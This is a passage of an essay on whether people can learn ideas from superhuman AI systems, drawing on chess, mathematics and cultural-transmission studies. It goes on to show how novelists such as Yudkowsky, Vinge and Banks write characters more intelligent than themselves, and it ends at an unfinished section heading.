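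In one of these positions, most players would continue attacking the weakened enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which gives the opponent time to prepare. Only this plan keeps its advantage. The researchers found such concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them by example.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores.

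| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct on new puzzles after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and in 24 of 52 afterwards, though each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase. They described some ideas as "clever" and others as "not natural". In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

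This is fairly good evidence that experts can follow some superhuman ideas after a short lesson. It fits the air conditioner case better than move 37 does, because the players needed to see worked examples first. But the study was very small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase.

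The choice of concepts matters more for how widely the result applies. Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, the researchers discarded the 97.6% that they could not teach to a weaker chess network. Some of these were probably uninformative, but others may have been too hard to teach, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's thinking people could follow. Learning an idea can take much less training than discovering it. After 50 rounds of training on a few examples of a concept, the weaker network reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of learning by self-play.

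The pupils were also among the best chess players alive. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because such players were the most likely to be able to learn the new ideas. An ordinary reader of a novel could study the same positions for an afternoon and learn little.

Ordinary people did learn from a machine in a larger experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. Each group had five successive generations, and participants after the first generation learned by watching a player they chose from the previous one. In the all-human groups, one person out of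 600 discovered the strategy. Another 15 groups included three machine players in the first generation, and in nine of these groups people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation.

The researchers had designed the task so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to learn, and people in this task could recognise the answer almost as soon as they saw it. Even so, in each generation of the groups that had started with machines, only about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses in their written descriptions of how they played.

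Brinkmann and colleagues also give an example of machine knowledge that people have not been able to learn. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but biologists use it as a tool and have not gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold. This is the closest case in these studies to the chimpanzee enjoying the cool air, though Brinkmann and colleagues write "not (yet)", leaving open the possibility that biologists will gain such intuitions later.

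### A proof that mathematicians could follow

In 2026 AI systems answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and mathematicians could read the ideas behind the answers. One question was about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. To measure the size of such a set, mathematicians add up 1/(a log a) over all its members a. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is very large, this total can be at most slightly more than 1. Before AI answered the question, the best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

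OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture in an autonomous run. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, and its core is simple enough to explain here. You start with a number n and divide it by one of the prime powers that divide it, chosen at random, where each power of a prime p has probability log p / log n. From 12, you divide by 2 or 4 with probability 28% each, and by 3 with probability 44%. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. You then repeat this with the result until you reach 1.

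You now have a chain, such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which each number divides all the ones before it. A primitive set can't contain two numbers from the same chain, because one would divide the other. So the chances that a random chain contains each member of the set can't add up to more than 1. The rest of the proof sets up the random chains so that they contain each large number a with probability about 1/(a log a). The total size of the set then can't be much more than 1 either.

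Looking back, Alexeev and colleagues found that much of the earlier work had implicitly used a chain too, but one that always removed the largest prime factor. The random version seems to have been overlooked since a paper Erdős published in 1935. The eight authors, who include Terence Tao, used it to prove several other results, among them a revised form of a conjecture long regarded as a master theorem for the field and a shorter proof of one that a co-author, Jared Lichtman, had already settled. They had AI help with many of these, but they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves. A company called Math Inc. also translated a version of the main proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. (Alexeev gives OpenAI as his address, so the group was not wholly independent of the company.)

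Here experts recognised a solution using mathematics they already knew, and understood it well enough to extend it. But the example doesn't show that people couldn't have invented the method. GPT-5.4 Pro found a short route that specialists had missed, which is a lesser feat than thinking on a level above theirs.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI as saying that its own audit had found these flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores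 y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

By late November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he expected errors, possibly serious, among the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field soon after they came out. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, and that he warned the community would need time to accept the results.

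Some readers had trouble following the manuscripts at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Poor writing could explain this without the mathematics being beyond human understanding. The quality of the writing varied greatly, and OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. Human mathematicians also write papers that their colleagues can't follow. For now, the manuscripts best fit the case in which people need more explanation before they can recognise a solution, though for many of them nobody has yet established that there is one.

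With Lean, a computer can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, so we can know the proof is correct even if no human has grasped the idea behind it. Techno-Science notes that this doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. But if a machine one day writes a proof that humans can never understand, we could still have excellent reasons to believe it.

### Fields with a scoreboard

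All of these examples come from fields where people can check the answers. Games of Go and chess end in a result, biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured proteins, and Lean can check a proof once someone has formalised it. Besides confirming what people had already understood, the checks gave them a reason to take a strange idea seriously and spend time learning it.

Brinkmann's experiment shows this most directly. Participants saw the players' average scores before choosing whom to learn from, and about 87% picked the highest scorer. Without those scores, a player who kept accepting losses would have looked incompetent. Brinkmann and colleagues accordingly argue that people will adopt a machine's discovery only if it is hard to find, possible to learn and recognisably advantageous. Similarly, the medieval householder could use the air conditioner without understanding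 the physics.

A plan to outmanoeuvre a government or win over an official has no such check until someone carries it out. If a superhuman adviser gave a novelist such a plan, some of its steps would probably look odd, as move 37 did. Neither the novelist nor the readers could tell which odd steps were brilliant and which were mistakes.

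## How can a writer make a character think better than the writer does?

Vinge's Law limits the thoughts an author can give a character, but not the problems the author can invent for the character to solve. Crossword setters start from the answers and write the clues afterwards, so they can publish puzzles they couldn't have solved if someone else had written them. Similarly, a novelist can start from an escape, build a locked room around it, and have the hero find the way out unaided.

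*Spock vs Holmes* (2021), a blog post, argues that Sherlock Holmes's reasoning is more impressive than the fact that he solves every case, because Arthur Conan Doyle already knew who did it. Doyle had to write that reasoning himself, but this was much easier than what Holmes appears to do.

Yudkowsky's *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts, describes three devices of this kind. katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, recommended the guide to LessWrong's readers soon after he finished it. According to Yudkowsky, the devices allow "a limited violation of Vinge's Law", because the character can end up with somewhat more intelligence than the author worked to put in.

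### Planting the means in earlier chapters

A character in trouble has to use whatever is at hand, but the author can find a solution first and then add the necessary tools to earlier chapters. Readers first see a tool as background, and later they see the character remember it under pressure.

The novelist Dan Wells gives an example in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the writing podcast Writing Excuses. In his novel *Bluescreen*, everyone has a computer in their head, and the heroine, a gamer and hacker, gets caught in a shoot-out between two gangs. Wells wanted her to stop it without picking up a gun. After a couple of days, he remembered that he had already written about pop-up adverts that intrude on people's vision, so he had her use them to blind both gangs. Wells was lucky that the adverts were already in the book, but he could also have gone back and added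 them, an option his heroine didn't have.

Planting fails if the tool is so obvious that readers solve the problem long before the character, or so faint that the solution looks like a cheat. It is especially hard when readers don't know what is possible in the story's world. *Larry Niven on Science Fiction Mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009) quotes Niven as writing that in a science fiction mystery, the murderer might have killed the victim by wishing it from outside a locked room, and the reader can't rule out time travel. His answer to how an author can still set a fair puzzle was "With great difficulty".

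Magic causes the same trouble in the best-known work of rational fiction, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In this long novel, published online in instalments, Harry arrives at the school for wizards already devoted to science. Yudkowsky told readers at the start that its mysteries were solvable and meant to be solved. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous critic su3su2u1 judges him by the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson's rule that an author's ability to resolve conflicts with magic is proportional to how well readers understand it. The critic complains that Yudkowsky rarely makes the rules clear but still solves most problems with magic. For example, readers never learn how broomsticks work, but later find that strapping one to a rocket lets you steer the rocket.

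### Choosing a puzzle the character can solve

An author can also choose only problems that the character can solve, while making them seem to arise by chance. Suppose an author can think of a good solution to one in ten of the problems that might come up in a story. Someone with the same ability who faced five random problems would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving them all. The author discards the problems they can't solve, so the character solves all five. Readers never see the discarded problems, so they take the five successes as a sign of general ability.

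In chapter 4 of Yudkowsky's novel, Harry learns that wizards use gold and silver coins, and that their bank will mint a customer's silver into coins for a fee of about 5%. He realises that he could trade gold for silver in the ordinary world, have the bank mint the silver, exchange the new coins for gold ones and repeat. In J. K. Rowling's original books, one gold coin is worth 17 silver coins. If gold costs 50 times as much as silver in the ordinary world, and all the coins weigh the same, each round would turn one gold coin into about 2.8 (50 × 0.95 / 17).

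su3su2u1 rather liked this scene but thought it gave Harry an easy win. Yudkowsky had made the wizards' economy foolish, the critic argues, so that Harry could explain what was wrong with it. The review suggests harder versions, such as goblins who make their coins from a special gold that only they can find. To write one of those, Yudkowsky would have needed a cleverer idea than buying cheap and selling dear.

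Selection helps detectives too. Holmes says that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable. In the comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), steven0461 objected that what remains is often less probable than a mistake in one of your proofs of impossibility. Carl Shulman added that you may also have missed an alternative. Holmes rarely has to worry about either problem, because Doyle decided how many explanations there would be and which clues would rule them out.

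Experienced readers use the author's choices as evidence. An anonymous commenter on the same post found it easier to solve a Holmes story by knowing Doyle's habits than by working through the clues. If Watson finds someone cold, that person turns out to be heartless, and the culprit is hardly ever a woman. A reader who learns these habits can solve the mystery without learning anything about detection.

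### Declaring success

Yudkowsky's remaining device is declared success, in which the author decides that a plan that merely seems good works in the story. The author can do this because an idea in a novel fails only if the author wants it to, whereas in real life many ideas that seem excellent fail for reasons nobody thought of.

The author only has to supply a plan that looks good. The reader watches it succeed and tends to conclude that the character foresaw how everyone would react, although the author simply decided how they would. The strength of AlphaGo's 37th move became clear only over the rest of a real game, but a novelist can vindicate any odd move by writing that it works.

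Declaring that a character succeeds takes only a sentence, while planting clues and choosing puzzles take some thought, so authors can easily overuse it. It fails with readers who know more about the subject than the author does, such as a sailor who notices that the clever manoeuvre would have sunk the ship. It also fails when the other characters are too obliging. Yudkowsky's guide offers a partial remedy, which is to give every character at least an "inner spark of optimization", meaning that even a guard or a shopkeeper tries in ordinary ways to get what they want. He warns that such characters will take any chance to ruin the plot, so the author has to arrange their situations carefully. Working out why the guard doesn't simply lock the door will probably improve the hero's plan.

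### Months of work, seconds of thought

Wells took a few days to think of using his pop-up adverts, but his heroine thinks of it in seconds, which fits Niven's remark about the months of work behind a character's quick solution. Writing Excuses sets this slow thinking as homework, in which listeners write down the first solution they think of to a character's problem, spend a week collecting others, and then compare them all.

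More time helps because it lets the author choose from more ideas. Suppose that one in fifty of an author's ideas for a scene is excellent. The first idea has a 2% chance of being excellent, but a hundred ideas have an 87% chance of including at least one excellent idea (1 − 0.98^100). If the author can recognise it and cut the rest, the character will seem to have thought of it immediately.

By the same calculation, extra time doesn't help an author who would never have the kind of idea that a much deeper mind has. The chance of finding one is zero however many ideas the author tries. It is also zero, in practice, if the author has such an idea but discards it as nonsense. Niven accordingly added that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. He had experience of this from inventing the Protectors, a species that a questioner in Slashdot's *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr.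 Larry Niven* called "unbelievably intelligent and clever".

### Borrowing other people's minds

Authors can also borrow other people's thoughts. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the podcast's hosts, says she can't do arithmetic, yet the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars* is a brilliant mathematician. Kowal leaves blanks in her manuscripts and asks experts, some of them astronauts, to fill them in. When the heroine has to explain a formula to Congress, Kowal uses one from a book by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun about travelling to Mars. The formula is so long that the heroine explains only about a sixteenth of it.

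A writer can borrow from other people's thinking. For *The Turing Option*, a novel about a young man who builds the first AI with a human-like mind, the novelist Harry Harrison planned the action and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky supplied the technical ideas. Yudkowsky's guide describes a way of borrowing that took no extra work from the people he borrowed from. He based the cynicism of his character Professor Quirrell on that of two friends, Robin Hanson and Michael Vassar. Because he respected them even when he thought they were wrong, he rejected any argument for Quirrell that he would have been embarrassed to attribute to them.

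Test readers can help by finding holes in a plan, and a serial novelist can ask a whole audience, as Yudkowsky did in 2015. At the end of chapter 113, Harry is about to die. He is naked, with only his wand, facing the resurrected dark wizard Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky stopped there and gave his readers a "final exam". They had 60 hours to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If anyone found one, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

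Harry had to succeed by his own efforts, using only abilities that the story had already shown. Nobody could persuade Voldemort to be good. Voldemort's followers would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which it is impossible to lie. Harry could now think as well as a perfect reasoner, but by Vinge's Principle, neither Yudkowsky nor his readers could say exactly what such a reasoner would do. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that, in practice, Harry was allowed to think of anything that a reader could explain how to do. A reader who answered that Harry should talk Voldemort into letting him go also had to work out what Harry should say.

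Harry had about a minute to find a solution, while a great many readers had 60 hours each. One reader who had avoided the online discussion reported thinking of two kinds of solution within 60 seconds, but not a complete plan. The first was based on Transfiguration, the magic of turning one thing into another.

Readers sent in many answers and the story continued, ending later that month with chapter 122, the subject of LessWrong's *[FINAL CHAPTER] Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015). In the published solution, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while he silently transforms a speck of his wand into thread too fine for anyone to notice, then uses the thread against all his enemies at once. Yudkowsky had set up this solution earlier in the story, where Harry could already transform part of an object, a technique Voldemort didn't know about, and had considered the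 wear on his wand.

Some readers thought this was unfair. One complained that the story had ruled out transforming air, and that Yudkowsky kept insisting Harry could not overcome any limit of magic in 60 seconds. These seemed like hints to look for an escape that didn't involve a spell. su3su2u1 complained more broadly that many of the readers' solutions, and Yudkowsky's own, relied on magic that the book had never properly defined.

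Under the exam's rules, Harry could have become cleverer than Yudkowsky if a reader had found a better escape and Yudkowsky had used it. But Yudkowsky presumably had a solution before he set the puzzle, and nothing in the published solution shows that it came from readers. The exam is therefore better evidence that readers could solve his puzzle than that he gave Harry their combined intelligence. Even if he had, Harry would have been no cleverer than a crowd with 60 hours to think. An author who took ideas from an AI model would likewise be limited to what the model could produce.

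### Thinking on the page

Most of these devices supply good answers. To make a character seem to think well, the author also has to show how the character forms, tests and revises beliefs. When something happens that doesn't fit what the character believed, they notice their confusion instead of explaining it away. They consider more than one explanation and work out what they would expect to see if each were true. Then they check, adjust their confidence based on what they find, and decide what to do if they turn out to be wrong.

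An ordinary author can follow all of these steps. People skip them mainly because they are hurried, frightened or fond of their first idea, and an author writing a scene need not be any of these. The character can therefore reason more consistently than the author does in daily life, even though the author understands every step.

In *Rationalist Fiction*, Yudkowsky complained that readers can't go home and do what Holmes does, because Holmes has no method they could copy. Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic, and his long chains of deduction always turn out to be correct. He usually leaves his reasoning for what Yudkowsky calls a "triumphant explanation afterward". Yudkowsky preferred A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, whose hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, has studied techniques that other people in his society also learn. Van Vogt tells the reader what some of these are and shows Gosseyn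 using them as events happen, for example when he deliberately separates two things that share a name.

Yudkowsky wrote that this approach requires the writer to know an interesting technique of reasoning in order to show a character using it. Van Vogt took his from General Semantics, a real system that Alfred Korzybski devised. Besides van Vogt's series, Yudkowsky could name only one science fiction or fantasy novel that met his full standard, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), a blog post that responds to his later guide, describes him as poorly informed about the competition. It cites Japanese series such as *Spiral* and *Umineko*, in which highly rational opponents had been fighting battles of wits for years.

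Holmes also had defenders in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One of them, Sideways, noted that Holmes usually begins by astonishing a client with a deduction from small details. He then explains it, which teaches the reader how to approach the main mystery. Another commenter, Nebu, remembered a story in which Watson described some odd round jewellery with square holes. Nebu would have recognised the pieces as Chinese coins on seeing them, but couldn't from the description.

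Doyle's "The Red-Headed League" shows how small the difference can be between giving readers a clue and withholding it. Holmes asks a shop assistant for directions, then tells Watson that he only wanted to see the knees of the man's trousers. Writing Excuses treats this as a clue that makes readers feel clever, since dirty knees suggest that the man has been digging a tunnel. In the story, however, when Watson asks what he saw, Holmes answers only "What I expected to see." Doyle doesn't mention the dirt until Holmes explains everything at the end, so readers know which observation matters but can't make it themselves.

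In Yudkowsky's novel, the reader often gets information that Harry doesn't use. In chapter 3, Harry hears the official account of how Voldemort fell. The narrator adds that Harry felt "a small, small note of confusion" about it but was too distracted to pay attention. The reader therefore learns that something is wrong with the account long before Harry works out what. This is a simple way to teach the habit of noticing confusion, though su3su2u1 found it heavy-handed.

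The scene after the exam shows more of the method. Voldemort lies unconscious, and Harry has five minutes to stop him for good. He first rules out imprisoning Voldemort, who can leave his body, and killing him permanently, because more than a hundred enchanted objects preserve him. Before trying anything else, Harry prepares to escape in case he fails. He then notices that the objects protect Voldemort only from death, so he can look for a way to stop him without killing him. A reader can follow each step and could have thought of it before Harry did.

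Planning for failure can also make an unlikely victory believable. One reader compared the exam unfavourably with a story in which an average man defeats a thousand-year-old vampire. The man prepares a long series of attacks and traps, so that when the vampire survives one, he runs into the next. The reader thought this showed realistically how much preparation a difficult task takes.

Writers undermine an intelligent character when the character's stated beliefs don't match what happens. *Spock vs Holmes* describes Julia Galef's tally, for her book *The Scout Mindset*, of the predictions made by Mr. Spock, the famously logical officer in *Star Trek*. She found that the more confident Spock was, the less likely he was to be right. The writers had him give the crew terrible odds of survival to create suspense, then let the crew survive. Because they knew how each episode would end, they could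 have made Spock an excellent forecaster without being good forecasters themselves. They only had to check that the things he called 90% likely happened about nine times in ten.

### Twenty seconds in a signal box

An invented scene can show how the devices work together. Nadia operates the signals at a small station on a single-track mountain railway. One evening, while the telephone is dead, a man in an inspector's coat comes in. He says he has walked along the track from the next station and tells her to let a special train through. It has been raining for an hour, but his shoes are dry.

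Nadia notices this and thinks of two explanations. The man may be an inspector who got a lift and didn't mention it, or an impostor who was hiding in the building before the rain began. She asks him where the special will wait for the evening train to pass. If he says the upper siding, she'll take him for an inspector. He says the lower siding, which a flood washed out on Monday. Every inspector on the line was supposed to sign the notice about it.

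Suppose she had thought it equally likely that he was an inspector or an impostor. She reckons that an impostor with an old map would give this answer 80% of the time, and an inspector, who might have been on leave on Monday, only 5% of the time. His answer is therefore 16 times as likely if he is an impostor, which raises her estimate that he is one from 50% to 94%. Because there is still a 6% chance that she is wrong, she keeps the signal at red, which would delay the special by only ten minutes if he is an inspector. She also pockets the key to the levers in case he tries to change the signal himself, and all of this takes her 20 seconds.

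The author first planned to have Nadia spot a fake badge, which any reader might have thought of. Writing a better version took longer. The author went back to chapter 2 to add the notice about the siding, and asked a retired signaller for advice. She said that on her old line, no train could leave while the telephone was out unless an inspector authorised it in person. That rule gave the impostor a reason to come. Two of the four test readers guessed the truth at once because the rain and the dry shoes were in the same paragraph, so the author moved the rain to the start of the chapter.

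| Work behind the scene | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ideas that the author threw away | 5 |
| Finding the dry shoes and the question about the siding | 6 |
| Planting the rain and the notice | 2 |
| The retired signaller's help | 3 |
| Four test readers, an hour each | 4 |
| Rewriting | 4 |
| Total | 24 |

Twenty-four hours is 86,400 seconds, so other people spent 4,320 seconds for each of Nadia's. This doesn't make her 4,320 times as clever as the author, and another 24 hours of work wouldn't have doubled her intelligence. Much of the time went into finding a problem that would suit the answer. The author knows little about trains, so the crisis depends on a siding and could not have depended on a brake fault, which a real signaller might also have faced.

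The author also helped by choosing what the man would say. He could have replied that the driver would decide where to wait, and Nadia would have learned nothing. The author thought of that reply but gave him the wrong answer about the siding instead. Her plan also needs the man to leave her alone once she has refused him, the key to stop him from reaching the levers, and the driver to see a red light through the rain. The plan works in the novel, but if each of these four things, including the man's answer, had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before, it would work 24% of the time.

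### How much cleverer is the character?

Nadia reasons well on the page, but that doesn't show she could solve problems her author couldn't. People usually test ability with problems whose answers the test-taker hasn't arranged. A fictional character can't take such a test, because the author would have to take it for them.

Critics of Yudkowsky's novel also complain that Harry wins because Yudkowsky arranged for him to win. In a review, the blogger su3su2u1 argues that although the novel talks a lot about science, Harry mostly looks at things, thinks hard and knows the answer. su3su2u1 also cites another blogger, nostalgebraist, who argues that expectations formed in a world without magic should be nearly worthless in a world with it. On this argument, Harry's quick conclusions should often be wrong, yet they keep turning out to be right.

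The villain can do some of the arranging too. *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2020) reports the view of a blogger called Hallquist, who found Harry's final escape unsatisfying because it requires Voldemort to behave as stupidly as a typical evil overlord. Voldemort does leave him his wand and go on talking to him. An author can always make a hero look cleverer by making the opposition worse, which goes against the guide's own advice to give everyone some intelligence. (The reviewer didn't mind, having never cared how Harry would win.)

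*On rationalist fiction* questions whether such characters are good models of rational thought. Thinking clearly takes time, energy, food and freedom from stress, which people in danger often lack. The post recommends treating the characters' reasoning as an exercise in critical thinking, from which the author may learn as much as the reader. Even a convincing display of method may teach readers less than they feel it does. Commenting on *Rationalist Fiction*, the blogger Scott Alexander praised a fantasy trilogy by R. Scott Bakker that shows its hero using his training. Alexander wrote that he always had a strong sense that he could do the same, "which remains right up until I actually try".

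These objections show that a clever character is weak evidence of a clever author and no evidence that the plan would work outside the book, but they don't show that the character is only as intelligent as the author. Doyle believed in spiritualism and in the Cottingley fairies, a hoax that two girls had produced with a camera. Holmes would have questioned how the photographs were made. As *Spock vs Holmes* observes, Doyle created someone more logical and sceptical than himself. He knew the rules of good reasoning well enough to write them down, and he could make Holmes follow them even when he didn't follow them himself.

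A character can therefore outdo the author in speed, consistency and borrowed knowledge. Yudkowsky claims about this much for his devices. He writes that you can sometimes get more intelligence out than you put in as labour, but "You cannot get something for nothing." Someone had to think of the siding, or at least recognise it as a good idea when a friend suggested it. He blames Hollywood's stock geniuses on writers who try to avoid even that and show the results of brilliant thinking after doing "literally zero cognitive work".

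## How do writers portray a mind they cannot follow?

Nadia's author could work longer or ask a retired signaller. Neither will help if a character needs an idea that no human could have, and the author has to write the story so that the reader never expects to see that idea. Vinge thought writers could keep a superior mind offstage, or show it as a child, in disguise, or after it had gone senile. Campbell had never mentioned the last option to him.

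### Offstage, young, disguised or senile

In *Golem XIV*, a book about two American supercomputers, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem keeps the more advanced one, Honest Annie, offstage. It has stopped communicating with the people who built it and, according to Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021), has apparently become more powerful than anyone could have imagined. Lem never has to write a line for it. The reader learns how far above us it is mainly from the other computer, Golem, which talks and ranks itself well below Honest Annie. This is easy for the author, but the reader gets only secondhand evidence of Honest Annie's intelligence, because its silence could equally mean that it had broken down.

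A superior mind is easier to show in a child. Stapledon (1936), in *Odd John*, follows John Wainwright, a boy of a new and superior human type. When John is about five and still in a pram, he asks how far you would have to go in a straight line to get back to where you started. His father invites a mathematician from the university, who soon returns with a colleague, and the two men talk with John for hours. A few days later, the family hears that two mathematicians have been sitting under a street lamp at two in the morning, drawing diagrams on the pavement and arguing about the curvature of space.

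The reader hears only the question that led to the long discussion. Stapledon could write that question because he set the scene in early 1915 but wrote it about twenty years later, after Einstein had proposed, in 1917, a finite universe in which such a journey would bring you home. An author can make a child seem brilliant by looking up what adults worked out later and having the child work it out first. The technique stops working when the child grows up, which is what Campbell meant when he said that a superhuman child moves out of the writer's reach.

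Vinge's example of disguise was Campbell's own story "The Idealists". A superior mind that wants to pass as an ordinary person has to talk and behave like one, and any novelist can write that. But even when the disguise comes off, the reader has seen only an ordinary person and must take the author's word that the character is smarter.

Vinge's example of senility was an episode of the television comedy *Quark*. He later used a more serious version of the idea in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where a dying superintelligence leaves part of itself in the hero, Pham Nuwen. Clute's *Introduction* (2020) describes Pham as a fragment of that being housed in a patched-up human psyche. Vinge could write Pham as a troubled man who sometimes knows things he shouldn't, and leave readers to imagine the mind the knowledge came from.

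### A galaxy that limits thought

Pham is a character in Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, in which the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be in each part of the galaxy. SF Encyclopedia describes four zones.

| Zone, from the centre outwards | What is possible there |
|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | No intelligence |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human intelligence and limited AI, but no travel faster than light |
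| Beyond | Superhuman AI and travel faster than light |
| Transcend | Minds that approach the godlike |

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge includes superintelligent beings but gives the human characters a reason to be away from them. Explorers in the Transcend wake an ancient and hostile superintelligence, the Blight. One ship escapes with something that may stop it and flees inwards to a planet near the Slow Zone. From then on, the most important characters are two children and the planet's native creatures, who resemble packs of dogs and live much as people did in the Middle Ages.

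Vinge told Blaschke that a writer can also get around the singularity with an enormous disaster that sends civilisation back to a lower level of technology. The Zones, which he called "a very tunable restriction on progress", are more flexible and let him put superhuman minds and human-scale characters in one book. He wasn't the first to limit intelligence by location. Clute traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had been slowing everyone's brains. But Clute thinks Vinge was the only writer rebuilding space opera at the time who made a galaxy truly fit to tell stories in.

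The restriction also gave Vinge material. *A Finite Future* (2011) notes that *A Deepness in the Sky*, the second Zones novel published, is unusual for a big space opera because it has no faster-than-light ships and a limit on technological progress. Much of the book is about how Pham builds a trading culture that can work with such slow ships. None of its characters knows that the Zones exist, so a reader of the first novel understands their universe better than they do.

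Even with the Zones, Vinge found it hard to write about the superhuman beings he called Powers. The first book opens with "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* takes this to be Vinge himself, wondering how an all-knowing narrator can describe minds from beyond the singularity. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls that the storyline set on the planet went smoothly from the start, but the one in space was "enormously difficult". He had written much of it with a different hero before deciding it was unacceptably weak. Replacing that hero with Pham gave him "a direct witness" to the nature of the Powers, and a romance he felt able to describe.

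The reviewer Meadows had only one complaint about *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which was that nearly all the aliens, including the Blight, one of the Powers, had "altogether too human a viewpoint". Meadows also reports Vinge's answer, from his working notes, that beings without such a viewpoint probably wouldn't have much to do with those who had one. This is reasonable, since a novel about human characters will mostly feature beings that bother with humans, but it also conveniently excuses Vinge from writing any other kind.

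The Zones can also mislead readers about superintelligence. Sullivan (1996), in the mailing-list message *Re: Zones of Thought*, calls them an "explicit gimmick" that lets normal humans exist and perceive the Powers. Crosby, another member of the list, had taken their moral to be that Powers can't do much at our level. That is true in the novel, but only because Vinge needed it to be. McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, quotes him as saying that the Zones are "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

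### Leaving out the moves

If the superior mind has to act in the story, the author can say what it wants and later show that it succeeded, without explaining how. This puts the reader in a state of Vingean uncertainty, like someone watching Deep Blue play chess who expects it to win but cannot predict its moves.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Iain M. Banks portrays one of the best game players in a civilisation without explaining enough of the rules for the reader to judge a single move. The hero travels to an empire where a vast tournament of a game called Azad decides who will be emperor. Banks describes the hero's moods, his exhaustion and the general course of his campaigns, and the reader always knows roughly who is ahead.

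Some readers consider it cheating to leave out the details of a brilliant character's thinking. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed writing about a chess master without showing any moves. The master could think about luring the enemy's defence out of position, or think in similar phrases that the commenter admitted would be evocative but meaningless. Another reader replied that they hated this technique, always noticed it, and would fail any book that used it. They made an exception for Yasunari Kawabata's *The Master of Go*, because Kawabata based it on a real match he had reported on, but not for Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, because Banks had not worked out its central game, Azad, in any detail.

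One commenter replied that it depends on what the story is about. Leaving out the moves will feel hollow in a story about chess, but it may not if chess is only the setting for something else. *The Player of Games* is at least as much about the empire as about the game, so on this view Banks didn't need to design a playable Azad. The commenter also conceded that for anyone who cares a great deal about intelligence, every story with a genius in it is partly about intelligence, so such a reader will always feel cheated.

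This is a fair defence of Banks as a novelist, but it gives readers no reason to believe in his hero's skill except that Banks says he wins. Unlike Kasparov's record, a fictional player's record is whatever the author writes, so the hero's victories are another case of declared success. An author can improve on this a little by first having the character succeed at something readers can judge, before moving on to feats they can't.

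An author can leave out far more by jumping ahead in time. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), the characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) are inside a stasis field, where no time passes, while the singularity happens. They emerge to find an Earth without people, which SF Encyclopedia compares to an abandoned playground. The plot is a murder mystery among those who are left, so Vinge only has to portray a detective and suspects of human intelligence.

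The empty planet conveys the scale of the change better than a description could have. But Vinge leaves out both the steps that led to it and the aims of whatever caused it, and the characters can learn very little from the outcome alone. They can't agree on whether humanity rose to a higher form of existence or something wiped it out, because either would have left the cities empty.

### A narrator who misses the point

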